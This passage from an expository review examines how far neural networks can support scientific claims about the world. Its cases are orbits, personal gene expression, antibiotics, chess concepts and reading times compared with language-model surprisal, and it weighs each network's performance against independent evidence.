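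Tamir and Shech also propose that the target of understanding is the relationships among features in the data, and that people should not expect the network to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan replies that scientists normally use those relationships to learn about something else. In her view, the network suggests a hypothesis about causes, which further research has to justify. The two sides disagree about what to call the target, but both deny that the network alone supports a causal claim.

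Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that the dependencies a network finds between, say, entries in medical records and later illness are real, but that researchers are uncertain which causal mechanisms produce them, which Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. Jensen thinks Sullivan expects too much of networks by treating them as how-possibly explanations, and instead compares them to phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without its cause. A tide table compiled from past records of high water is an example. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, make a similar comparison and argue that people build machine-learning models mostly without drawing on the theory of the field being studied. If this is right, a network starts with less claim to be an explanation than Schelling's board did, because Schelling's rule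 specified a candidate cause.

### Five conditions for understanding why

Beisbart asks what a scientist would need in order to understand an event that her network predicted. Suppose a network forecasts a thunderstorm from the day's temperatures and air pressures, and the storm arrives. He sets out five conditions for saying that she understands why:

1. She has an explanation, i.e. an argument that leads to the storm and does something more than predict it, such as citing a law, a cause or a mechanism.
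2. The explanation is correct, at least in its main points.
3. She accepts it.
4. She can reason with it, for instance to work out what would have happened in drier air.
5. She has a justification for accepting it.

The scientist can write the network's forecast of a storm as an argument with two premises. The first gives the temperatures and pressures at noon. The second is that the later weather depends on these values in the way that the network's function f specifies. The storm follows from these premises. She can write a conventional weather simulation in the same form, but its second premise breaks down into statements such as that air obeys the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and apply to many other systems. The network's second premise might also break down into laws or causes, but she doesn't know whether it does, so she has no explanation to accept, justify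 or reason with.

Researchers have sometimes found a law inside a network. One network learned the law of gravitation from the orbits of the planets, but its design already included forces between pairs of bodies and two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart describes such cases as "explanation in, explanation out".

His objection differs from Sullivan's worry about links. A long record of correct forecasts is strong evidence that the network tracks the weather, but it leaves open whether the network contains any explanation of the weather.

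He grants that researchers can learn about causes by running a network many times with different inputs. In one study of the global temperature record, another kind of machine-learning model reproduced the observed warming when its input included the human influence on the climate, but not when the researchers left this out. The reasoning is sound only if no other cause of warming changes along with the input that the researchers change. To know this, they must already know a lot about the causes.

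### Auditing a network and learning from it

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) explains precisely what scientists can learn about the world from a network without a theory of its inner workings. It first separates auditing a network from using it to draw inferences about the world. An auditor asks about the network itself, such as whether it discriminates or why it fails. She judges it against known answers or standards, and can reasonably test it on inputs that would never occur. A scientist drawing an inference about the world trusts the network and hopes to learn from it, so she may use only inputs that could occur. She should normally audit it first.

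By this standard, ablations and patches inside language models are audits. Some audits give grounds for trusting a network, but an audit result isn't itself a finding about the phenomenon the network represents.

The inference relies on a fact about training. Suppose three students have the same recorded attributes and get 8, 10 and 15 in mathematics. A network that sees only those attributes has to predict the same grade for all three. Under squared loss, which averages the squared errors, the best prediction is the mean, 11:

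((8 − 11)² + (10 − 11)² + (15 − 11)²) / 3 ≈ 8.7

Predicting 10 gives about 9.7, and every other number is also worse than 11. The ideal predictor under squared loss is therefore E[Y | X], the average of the outcome Y given everything the network receives as input, X. If training minimizes the average absolute error instead, the ideal prediction is the median, 10. If it minimizes the number of wrong categories, the ideal is the most probable category.

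A good network approximates the ideal predictor, and the ideal predictor is a fact about the world the data came from. A scientist can therefore use the network to answer a question about the world if knowing the ideal predictor would be enough to answer it.

### A question about grades in five steps

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the method with Laura, an invented researcher who has real data on Portuguese school students and wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills. She first fits a straight line, in which each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics, on a grade scale of 0 to 20. She then trains a neural network on all the attributes in the data, such as age and parents' education. The squared error on new students falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but no weight in the network corresponds to the 0.77, so Laura has to get her answer another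 way.

Laura asks for the average mathematics grade among students with Portuguese grade x, which is written E[Y | Portuguese = x].

Laura should check that the ideal predictor would answer her question. It gives the average for each full set of attributes, so she must average over the attributes she didn't ask about. Suppose half of the students with 12 in Portuguese study a lot and half study little. If the ideal predictor gives 13 for the first group and 9 for the second, the answer for students with 12 is 11. To calculate it, she needs the ideal predictor and the proportion of students with that grade in each group.

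The next step is to apply the same calculation to the actual network. The calculation must be continuous, meaning that it gives nearly the right answer for a network close to the ideal predictor.

Laura doesn't know the exact proportions, so she estimates the result by averaging the network's predictions over the students in her records. Because grades vary with the day and the teacher, she also adds six copies of the data with each Portuguese grade moved up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. The resulting curve rises clearly only between about 8 and 17.

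The answer can be wrong because the network differs from the ideal predictor (model error) or because the records are only a sample (estimation error). Laura estimates both by repeating the work with different samples of the data and measuring how much the curve moves. The curve is well determined between 8 and 17 and very uncertain outside that range, where there are few students. Most of the uncertainty is model error.

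Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the last step. Repeated trainings show how much the answer varies by chance, but they can't reveal an error that every training shares. The confidence interval therefore relies on the assumption that the training procedure finds the ideal predictor on average, which Laura can't test.

They recommend the method mainly where X is easy to observe and Y is expensive to measure or lies in the future, so that the network can fill gaps in the data. The answer also describes only an association, so Laura can't use it to determine whether extra Portuguese lessons would improve anyone's mathematics. She could estimate that effect from a predictor if the data covered the factors that influence both subjects, or if some of the data came from an experiment in which schools assigned the lessons.

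### Two inputs that never differ

Suppose that patients take different doses of a drug and a nurse writes each dose on a chart. X1 is the dose a patient took, X2 is the number on the chart, and Y is the amount of the drug in the patient's blood an hour later, measured in units that make Y equal to X1. The nurse never makes a mistake, so X2 is always a copy of X1 in the data. Network A outputs X1, network B outputs X2, and network C outputs half of each:

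output of C = 0.5 × X1 + 0.5 × X2

All three predict every patient's result perfectly, including those of new patients in the same hospital.

| Change | Network A | Network B | Network C | Drug in the blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose and chart both rise by 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Only the chart rises by 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |

An experimenter who changes only the chart entry will correctly report that network B depends on it. If she then concludes that chart entries affect the drug in people's blood, she is wrong, and no further experiment on B will reveal the mistake. She would have got the right answer from network A, but only by luck, because nothing in the data favours A over B.

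If she had followed the five steps, she would have stopped at the second. The ideal predictor gives the average of Y for each combination of X1 and X2 that occurs. No patient has a dose of 2 and a chart entry of 3, so the predictor can't be used to find the effect of changing the chart alone. It can be used to find how much of the drug to expect in patients whose charts show 2. These patients all have a dose of 2, so all three networks correctly predict 2.

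Experimenters who shuffle inputs can cross this boundary without noticing. Suppose doses of 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, and an experimenter sets every chart to 2 but leaves the doses unchanged. The average outputs are then 1 for network A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C. Freiesleben and colleagues accept such unrealistic inputs for auditing a network but not for drawing conclusions about the world.

Training with several seeds doesn't help either. Consider the simplest possible network:

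output = w1 × X1 + w2 × X2

Since the two inputs are always equal, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights therefore stays constant, and training stops when they add up to 1. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the network responds to the chart with a strength of 0.3 only because of where the weights began. If the starting weights of a hundred networks scatter evenly around zero, the average response to the chart will be close to 0.5, with a narrow confidence interval, even though the chart's effect in the patients is 0.

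To settle the matter, researchers need patients whose dose and chart differ, either because the nurse made mistakes or because somebody altered the charts on purpose. In real data, two inputs are more often near-copies than exact copies. Only the few cases in which they differ then provide information about their separate effects, and a network can fit those cases poorly with little loss of average accuracy.

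*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) argues that modern machine learning works best on data with very many variables that serve as proxies for the ones that matter. In such data, it argues, many incompatible mechanisms would generally produce essentially the same relationships within the range that the data cover. Accurate predictions and a coherent explanation are therefore not enough to show that someone has discovered a mechanism.

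### Whole, parts or nothing

The three networks also show why a dispute about how networks represent the world matters. In a traditional scientific model, each part stands for something. Newton's formula for the attraction between two bodies has one symbol for each mass, one for the distance and one for the force, so a physicist can read facts about the bodies from the formula. Some researchers expect close study to reveal a similar correspondence in networks, in which particular units or groups of units stand for particular things.

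Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that a finding about a network's parts is a finding about the world. One unit in an image network responds to cat faces, car bodies, and bees. Nothing in ordinary training requires a unit to stand for one thing, and dropout discourages it. When researchers alter a unit that seems to stand for a concept, the prediction often doesn't change as it would if the concept had changed. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a network represents its target only as a whole, through the relation between its inputs and outputs. Others go further and hold that a network's parameters are only tools for prediction and have no meaning of their own.

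The argument from single units has lost some force since 2022, because researchers now look for combinations of units, with methods such as distributed alignment search. But finding a combination that behaves like a variable does not by itself establish anything about the world. In the gravitation network, for example, certain values matched the forces that Newton's law gives, in suitable units of measurement. Beisbart points out that it was people who identified these values as forces, and they could do so because they already had the law for comparison.

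Reading network B part by part is a problem, since its weight of 1 on the chart would stand for an influence that doesn't exist. It is also hard to accept that B represents nothing, because its predictions are right, and they are right because the data came from real patients. Reading the network as a whole fits best. B correctly represents how chart entries correlate with drug levels among patients like those in the data, and it represents nothing about what would happen if someone altered a chart.

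On this account, researchers can learn less about English from a language model's parts than from its predictions. Under a language model's usual loss, the ideal predictor gives the true probability of each possible next token. A good model can therefore estimate how often writers follow "the keys to the cabinet" with "are". The model should be trained only to predict text, because chat models receive further training for other aims. The theory also assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one source, which is only roughly true of text collected from the internet.

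Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that different types of agreement share units can't be put in this form. Two models could assign the same probability to every sentence and differ completely in which units the types of agreement share. The five steps therefore can't be used to estimate anything about English from the overlap.

### Networks as measuring instruments

A network might also tell scientists about the world the way a thermometer does. Jensen and Stoll (2026) discuss this use of machine-learning models in *Coordinating Machine Learning Models for Measurement*. A thermometer's user needs the reading to depend on the temperature and little else. The thermometer doesn't explain heat, and no part of it has to resemble what it measures. On this view, a network's opacity is not in itself an objection, and much of what Sullivan calls link uncertainty becomes a matter of calibration,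 which means comparing the instrument's readings with values known in some other way.

Philosophers of measurement use the term "problem of coordination" for the difficulty of calibrating the first instrument that measures a quantity. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets warmer, one seems to need a thermometer that already works. Scientists made progress by using fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, and by comparing thermometers of different designs. Researchers can similarly check a network that classifies moles against biopsies, which are an independent measure. For other quantities, such as a patient's general risk of illness, there may be no independent measure better than the records the network learned from.

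The three drug networks show that calibration under ordinary conditions can miss a fault. All three match blood tests exactly when the charts are right, but if the nurse writes 100 for a patient who took 10, network A reads 10, B reads 100 and C reads 55. An instrument maker would look for such cases in advance by listing what could disturb the reading and varying those things one at a time. Deep Patient's trouble with diabetes suggests a disturbance of this kind, in which the reading depends on doctors' testing habits as well as on the patient's health.

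The comparison works better for a network's outputs than for experiments on its parts. Someone who drains the mercury from a thermometer learns how the thermometer works but nothing new about the weather. Researchers could still use an internal value as a reading if they calibrated it. If a combination of activations in Gemma rises whenever the subject of a sentence is plural, they could check it against sentences that people had labelled, then use it to count plural subjects in a large collection of text. The labelled sentences would be the evidence that it measures plurality, and an ablation showing that Gemma relies on the same activations to choose its verbs would add little to that evidence.

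## Findings inside networks that were checked against the world

Researchers can test a claim they draw from a network against evidence from outside the network, such as sentences that people have labelled. They have done this in physics, genetics, drug discovery and chess. In these cases the networks were already good at the tasks they were trained on, so the tests also show how strongly that success supported further claims drawn from the networks.

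### Newton's law in simulated orbits

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses with the sun at one focus, and with these he could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet:

F = G × m1 × m2 / r²

Here m1 and m2 are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would get as far as Newton. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws, wrote the positions of the planets as sequences of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

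They then trained the network further on a small amount of data about force and examined how it filled in the rest. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the others badly. In a larger test, they trained it on force values from about 9,000 systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples and got five different formulas. One of them was

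F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m1))

which doesn't mention distance at all.

The researchers knew the right answer because they had written it into the simulation. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the most similar known cases, and the same search then found Newton's law in all five samples. The data and the search were therefore good enough, and the fault lay in what the network had learned or in how the extra training used it. Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial language models the orbits from five systems, with 10 of the 450 force values for each. Most of the models' estimates of the missing values were poor, although their training text presumably contained Newton's law many times. The researchers did not tell the models that the values were forces.

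Vafa and colleagues suspect that a network may keep only the information that its next prediction requires. Their best evidence comes from networks trained on records of Othello games, which chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one.

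Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure with orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded the positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training the network had no information that neighbouring bins were close together. Even after training, Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from the network's representations of these words with an R² of only 0.86, which is too imprecise for the network to calculate r accurately.

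Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler simulated orbits, with coordinates given as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use, since Newton's mechanics needs only the latest two. The table gives the R² for recovering two kinds of quantity from the activations.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Long forecasts |
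|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | More accurate |

Like Kepler, the network with the long record fitted a curve to many points, which made its predictions less sensitive to noise and therefore more accurate. Someone who chose between the two networks by accuracy would have picked the one that represented force less precisely.

Recovering force from the activations doesn't show that the network used it. The task was also easier than the original because the sun's gravity had the same strength in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas the stars in Vafa and colleagues' task differed in mass.

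### Newton's law from real orbits

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) obtained Newton's law of gravitation from a network, using 33 years of data on the real solar system. Beisbart calls this kind of network "explanation in, explanation out". One component takes the relative position of two bodies and returns three numbers. To predict a body's acceleration, the network adds up these outputs for that body and divides the sum by an adjustable number attached to it. By Newton's second law, acceleration is force divided by mass, so training can fit the data only if the component's output acts as the force and the adjustable number acts as the mass. The network also makes the earth's pull on the moon equal and opposite to the moon's pull on the earth, which is Newton's third law.

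The researchers trained this network on 30 years of data for 31 bodies, applied symbolic regression to the component and got Newton's formula for gravity. The network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. When they replaced the component with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The masses of small moons such as Phoebe remained hard to estimate because their gravity barely affects the orbits of other bodies.

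The comparison with known masses was possible only because astronomers had already measured them. But the formula also predicted the remaining three years of orbits more accurately than the network it came from, and researchers could run that test even for a law nobody knew. Lemos and colleagues say the rediscovery also depended on assuming spherical symmetry, and they recommend treating such formulas as candidates for further experiments. The networks of Vafa and colleagues had no part designed to represent a force, so the same search could not be applied in a comparable way.

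### DNA models and real people

Unlike physicists, who knew what the orbit networks should have found, geneticists often don't know which differences in DNA affect a gene, but they can measure the effects. A gene's expression is the amount of RNA that a cell makes from it, which depends partly on the surrounding DNA. The Enformer network predicts a gene's expression from about 197,000 letters of DNA around the gene's start. Its developers trained it on the reference genome, a single standard human sequence.

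To probe such a network, researchers change one letter of the input and run it again, which they call in-silico mutagenesis:

effect of a variant = prediction with the changed letter − prediction with the original letter

If the network has learned how DNA controls genes, this difference should show whether a variant (a place where people's DNA differs) raises or lowers expression, even for variants that nobody has studied.

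Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, tested Enformer's predictions of gene expression using DNA and brain tissue from 839 people. When they gave Enformer the reference sequence for 13,397 genes, its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the genes' average expression. They then gave it each person's own sequence for 6,825 genes and compared its predictions with the differences in expression between people. The correlations for individual genes ranged from −0.76 to 0.84 and averaged 0.01.

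Both results can be true. Suppose gene A averages 10 units and gene B averages 100, and people vary by about 2 units around each average. A network that predicts 10 and 100 for everybody scores almost perfectly across genes but gives no information about why one person has more of A than another.

Enformer's predictions varied between people, and for 598 genes their correlation with the measurements was statistically significant. For 195 of these genes the correlation was negative, so the network predicted higher expression for people who had lower expression. It did well on the gene *DDX11*, with a correlation of 0.85. Mutagenesis traced that prediction to a single DNA letter, which a separate statistical analysis had also identified as the cause.

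To investigate the errors, Sasse and colleagues also used mutagenesis on 256 genes to find the variants responsible for the differences in Enformer's predictions. For 85% of the genes, there were five or fewer. Where the predictions ran the wrong way, almost all of these variants had the opposite effect in the network from the one geneticists had measured in people. Adding up the effects of single letters gave a reasonable approximation of the network's output for 95% of the genes examined, so the analysis described the network accurately even though what it implied about the genes was false.

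Better predictions were possible with a much simpler method, PrediXcan, which fits a separate linear formula for each gene to data from many people. Its average correlation across people on 1,570 genes was 0.26, compared with 0.02 for Enformer. PrediXcan can't predict the effect of a variant that was missing from its data, whereas a network that had learned the general rules could.

*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern for four networks, using data from 421 people and 3,259 genes. Correlations between predicted and measured expression were 0.33 to 0.57 across genes on the reference sequence, but centred on zero across people. The networks' predictions for the same gene often differed in the direction of the effect, though they were more similar in its strength. The networks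 seem to identify many of the variants that matter, but not whether these raise or lower expression. Comparing the four networks' predictions would have revealed this problem even without measurements from people, but if the predictions had matched, they could still all have been wrong.

AlphaGenome, a newer model from Google DeepMind, reads a million letters of DNA at a time. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, compared it with Enformer on 300 genes in 953 people. Across 3,430 gene-tissue pairs, Enformer's correlation was negative for 1,873 (55%) and AlphaGenome's for 971 (28%). For the gene *CUTALP* in lung tissue, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and 0.82 with AlphaGenome. But AlphaGenome's median correlation was only 0.07 higher, and conventional models trained on data from individuals still did better overall.

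The developers' own paper, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, reports that people with one variant near the gene *APOL4* have lower expression of it, and that AlphaGenome predicts this reduction. Mutagenesis around the variant suggests that the variant lowers expression by breaking a signal the cell uses to splice RNA. The developers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how often the network finds the right mechanism.

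Another approach is to train networks on the genomes of many people. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, found that this improves predictions for new people but not for genes left out of the extra training. The network has apparently learned more about what particular variants do than about general rules that apply to unfamiliar genes. According to Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, even the high scores across genes come largely from distinguishing genes that are switched on from those that are switched off. They consider predicting expression from personal genomes far from solved for the study of disease.

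### Antibiotics from chemical substructures

Wong and colleagues (2024) searched for new classes of antibiotics using graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. According to the review *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, they trained the networks on data from 39,312 compounds to predict antibiotic activity and toxicity to human cells. They then applied the networks to 12,076,365 other compounds.

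A network's high score for a molecule doesn't show which part of the molecule is responsible. One way to find out is to cut parts of the molecule away and keep the smallest piece that the network still scores highly. Wong and colleagues identified substructures that accounted for predicted antibiotic activity, and proposed them as the basis of new classes of antibiotic. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, a review, describes the work as an example of explainable deep learning. The proposal implied that compounds with these substructures would act against real bacteria. The researchers tested the top compounds in the laboratory, and *Addressing antimicrobial resistance* reports that the tests were successful.

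Finding antibacterial compounds demands less of a network than predicting gene expression in individuals. Suppose 1 in 1,000 compounds in a collection works, but 1 in 10 of the network's top-ranked compounds does. Testing only the top-ranked compounds then takes a hundredth of the laboratory work per working compound. The network is wrong about nine out of ten of them, but tests on bacteria show which to keep.

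Researchers have also found antibiotics by prediction alone. Stokes and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 compounds tested against the bacterium *E. coli* and discovered halicin, an antibiotic that works in a new way and is chemically distant from known ones, according to *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*. Another team trained a network on about 7,500 molecules tested against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a drug-resistant hospital germ, and found abaucin. Finding an active compound is therefore not enough to show that an explanation taken from the network was right. Chemists could test the explanation by comparing high-scoring compounds that contain the substructure it identifies with equally high-scoring ones that don't, or by altering the substructure in an active compound and checking whether the compound still works. The explanation may not need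 to be right to find a drug, because laboratory tests measure what the compound does.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human instruction, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that human players might not have. They showed four of the world's top grandmasters positions typical of each concept, and all four became better at solving such positions.

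The experiment tested whether people can learn from the extracted concepts, and it appears they can. If the method had found only meaningless patterns in the network, the positions chosen with it should not have helped. The players might also have improved through practice, or from seeing strong moves of any kind, so the best comparison would be with grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions. Four players are also too few to show how much a typical grandmaster would gain. Schut and colleagues are cautious about whether the concepts are new, saying that AlphaZero may encode knowledge beyond what people have.

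Whether the concepts are good chess is a separate question, and the network's success at its own task is stronger evidence on it than it was with orbits. A chess move is good if it helps to win, and AlphaZero won. The rules of chess are completely known, so there is no hidden law, like the force behind an orbit, that the network could have missed while still playing well.

### Genetic findings tested in 2026

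Evo 2 is a network trained on DNA sequences. Its developers used a sparse autoencoder on its activations and reported a feature that responds to prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, independently tested this feature. In some genomes the feature was active in the prophage regions and quiet elsewhere, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier based on the same network scored 0.680. The feature tracks something real in bacterial genomes, but less reliably than the label "prophage feature" suggests.

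The evidence is weaker for a similar claim about human cells, that the attention scores of networks trained on gene activity in single cells show which genes control which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested whether the scores add anything to ordinary expression statistics, and found that they mostly reflect genes being active together. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, so the scores can't be read as a map of gene control. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports that these networks also don't yet predict the effects of disturbing a gene better than simpler methods do. It concludes that interpretability research explains "the *model*, not the *world*", though it describes the results for protein models as more promising.

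The most convincing positive result combines networks with new laboratory measurements. People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. *Mapping functional non-coding variation in individual human genomes* determines which variants lie on which copy and measures the activity of each copy separately. Both copies are in the same cells, so a difference between them can't come from the person's age, diet or illness. One variant was associated with a change in the expression of the gene *PIK3R5*. The likely reason, based on deep-learning models, is that the variant damages a site where the protein OCT2 binds to an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that boosts a gene's activity from a distance.

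In this study, the evidence that expression differs came from the cells, and the networks provided a possible explanation. The explanation is less certain than the difference because other variants on the same copy might contribute. The researchers present the method as a way to choose variants for further validation.

### Accurate descriptions and accurate networks

An accurate description of a network supports a claim about the world only if the network matches the world in the relevant respect. Good performance on the training task is evidence of that match for some claims but not for others.

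| Study | What the network's performance had already shown | What the further claim added |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues, orbits | Where planets will be in similar solar systems | Which force moves them |
| Sasse and colleagues, DNA | Which genes are more active on average | Which letters make a gene more active in one person than in another |
| Wong and colleagues, antibiotics | Which compounds are likely to be active | Which part of a compound makes it active |
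| Schut and colleagues, chess | Which moves win | Whether strong players can learn the ideas behind them |

Variants had the effects on Enformer's output that mutagenesis assigned to them, but this wasn't enough to establish their effects outside the network. With the antibiotics, a laboratory can confirm that a compound works even if the explanation for its high score is wrong. Only Lemos and colleagues could read a law directly from a component, and they had designed that component to represent a force. In every case where the claim held up, the evidence for it came from measurements or from facts that researchers already had.

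Accurate descriptions of a network still have two uses. They help researchers diagnose errors, as when Sasse and colleagues traced wrong predictions to a few variants, or when Liu and colleagues found the blurred map of positions. They also suggest which experiments to do first. Hu and colleagues recommend this second use but warn that a mechanism found in a model can't replace independent evidence from the field concerned.

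Sasse and colleagues tested Enformer on 6,825 genes. For *DDX11*, it matched the measurements and identified the right letter, so that result alone would have made it look like a reliable guide to personal DNA. But among 184 genes whose causal variants were already known, its predictions went in the wrong direction for 80 (43%), not much better than chance. A single confirmed variant, such as the ones for *APOL4* and *PIK3R5*, can therefore support a claim about that gene, but it is little evidence of how reliable the network is for other genes.

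## From language models to human language and thought

Geneticists can check what Enformer implies about a gene by measuring RNA in cells. Psychologists can't directly measure the rule by which a person forms a question or chooses between two gambles, so they infer it from answers, errors and response times. Many now compare this behaviour with the output of language models, which often resembles it closely. Two systems can behave alike for different reasons, so the resemblance doesn't by itself show that a model works as people do.

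### The direction of the inference

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote out in formal logic an argument that they found throughout research comparing networks with minds and brains. Let P be the statement that a model's results correlate with human data, and let Q be the statement that the model does what people do. The argument is then:

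If P, then Q. P. Therefore Q.

The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin reject its first premise because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They compare two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and tell the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Someone who opened the digital clock would learn nothing about the gears in the other.

Researchers don't apply the premise consistently either. If matching human data implied doing what people do, then a model that doesn't do what people do couldn't match human data. Image networks sometimes label a panda as a gibbon after pixel changes that nobody can see, so they don't do what people do. Few researchers infer from this that the networks never matched human data. They usually say that the networks need further adjustment.

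The converse premise, that the model's results will match human data if it does what people do, is more plausible. Given this premise, a mismatch shows that the model doesn't do what people do, but a match doesn't show that it does. Inferring from a match that it does would be affirming the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained when a pipe may have burst.

In practice a mismatch is less decisive than this, because the prediction also depends on two assumptions: that the model and the people did the same task, and that the researcher compared the right output with the right human measure. A mismatch shows only that the model or at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

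A match can still be evidence if the best explanation for it is that the two processes are similar. Guest and Martin point out that this reasoning has the same logical form as the fallacy, and that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from. A researcher therefore needs to know how well other models would have done.

### Rival models and severe tests

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't use the same process as people, and that a model with the same process would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If models with quite different processes would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises her confidence that the process is the same only from 50% to about 51%. If they would pass 10% of the time, a pass raises it to about 90%. In the second case the test is severe, meaning that a wrong model would probably fail it.

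An average score over many questions is rarely a severe test. If every theory predicts the same answers to 90 questions out of 100, a model can score 90% and get all ten informative questions wrong. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises researchers to build comparisons around the conditions on which theories disagree. It divides the work into four stages and uses as its example a study in which Taylor Webb and colleagues gave language models a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes.

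| Stage | In the puzzle study | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the task | Replace the shapes with grids of digits that follow the same rules | The new version may lose what made the original informative |
| Link the model's output to a human measure | Let the model choose among the answers that people saw, or test whether its activations encode the rules | Another link may give another result |
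| Compare the model with people | Check accuracy, response times and types of error as the puzzles get harder | A good average may hide failures on the critical puzzles |
| Compare several models | Change the model, the format or the prompt, and see when the match disappears | Success in a single model shows only that a match is possible |

Suitable rivals for the last stage include established psychological theories, other networks, and simple programs that only count short sequences of words. Researchers can also ablate part of a network and see whether a humanlike effect disappears. If it does, the network needs that part to produce the effect, but people may produce it differently.

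Roll and colleagues looked for classical aphasia syndromes in damaged language models and did not find them. This was a fairly severe test, because a model is unlikely to produce such a specific pattern of symptoms merely by making mistakes.

### Surprisal and reading times

People's eyes move over a page at a measurable speed, but a language model outputs probabilities. To compare the two, researchers need a linking hypothesis, a stated rule that turns one quantity into the other. The most common rule for reading uses surprisal:

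surprisal of a word = −log p(word | the words before it)

This is also the loss that the model would incur on the word during training. Surprisal theory holds that people take longer over less predictable words, and that the extra time is proportional to surprisal:

reading time = a + b × surprisal + effects of the word's length and frequency

Suppose b is 20 milliseconds. A word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7 and adds 14 milliseconds, while a word with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6 and adds 92.

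*Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) reports that surprisal improved predictions of reading times in every language tested, and that a straight line fitted as well as more complicated curves. This is good evidence for the link between surprisal and reading time in ordinary text, but garden-path sentences are a harder test. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "fell".

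*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers estimate b from ordinary sentences, then use that value to predict how much longer people will spend on "fell", and on the next two words if there are any, than they would in an unambiguous version of the sentence. If surprisal explains all the difficulty of reading, the same b should work for easy and hard sentences. But models assign such words lower surprisal than people's reading times imply, so the predicted delay is too short. The study tests one possible explanation, that models keep many readings of a sentence open at once while people keep few.

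How well surprisal predicts reading times also depends on the model. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) compared five GPT-Neo and eight OPT models on two collections of reading times. The better a model was at predicting text, the worse its surprisal predicted reading times. Larger models increasingly underestimated the time people spent on nouns and adjectives, probably because they had been trained on enough text to predict words that a human reader couldn't. Suppose a small model gives the word "scalpel" a probability of 0.05 and a large one gives it 0.4. If b is 20 milliseconds, they predict delays of about 60 and 18 milliseconds. If readers slow down by 55 milliseconds, the small model's estimate is closer, even though the large model predicted the word better.

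Changing how a model is linked to human behavior can also reverse the conclusion about a single model. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) examines people who read the same passage twice. Surprisal calculated in the standard way predicted their reading times, and the relationship was linear, as the theory predicts. The researchers also calculated surprisal with the passage already in the model's context, to match the reader's situation. Surprisal then fell almost to zero and did not predict reading times, probably because the model could reproduce the passage from its context.

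The second calculation seems fairer, since the people had also seen the passage before. But it makes the model look quite unlike a human reader, who doesn't remember a page word for word after one reading. The standard calculation fits better because it leaves out information that the people had, so its good fit is weak evidence that the model and the reader use the past in the same way. The standard calculation may still be a useful estimate of how hard the words are.

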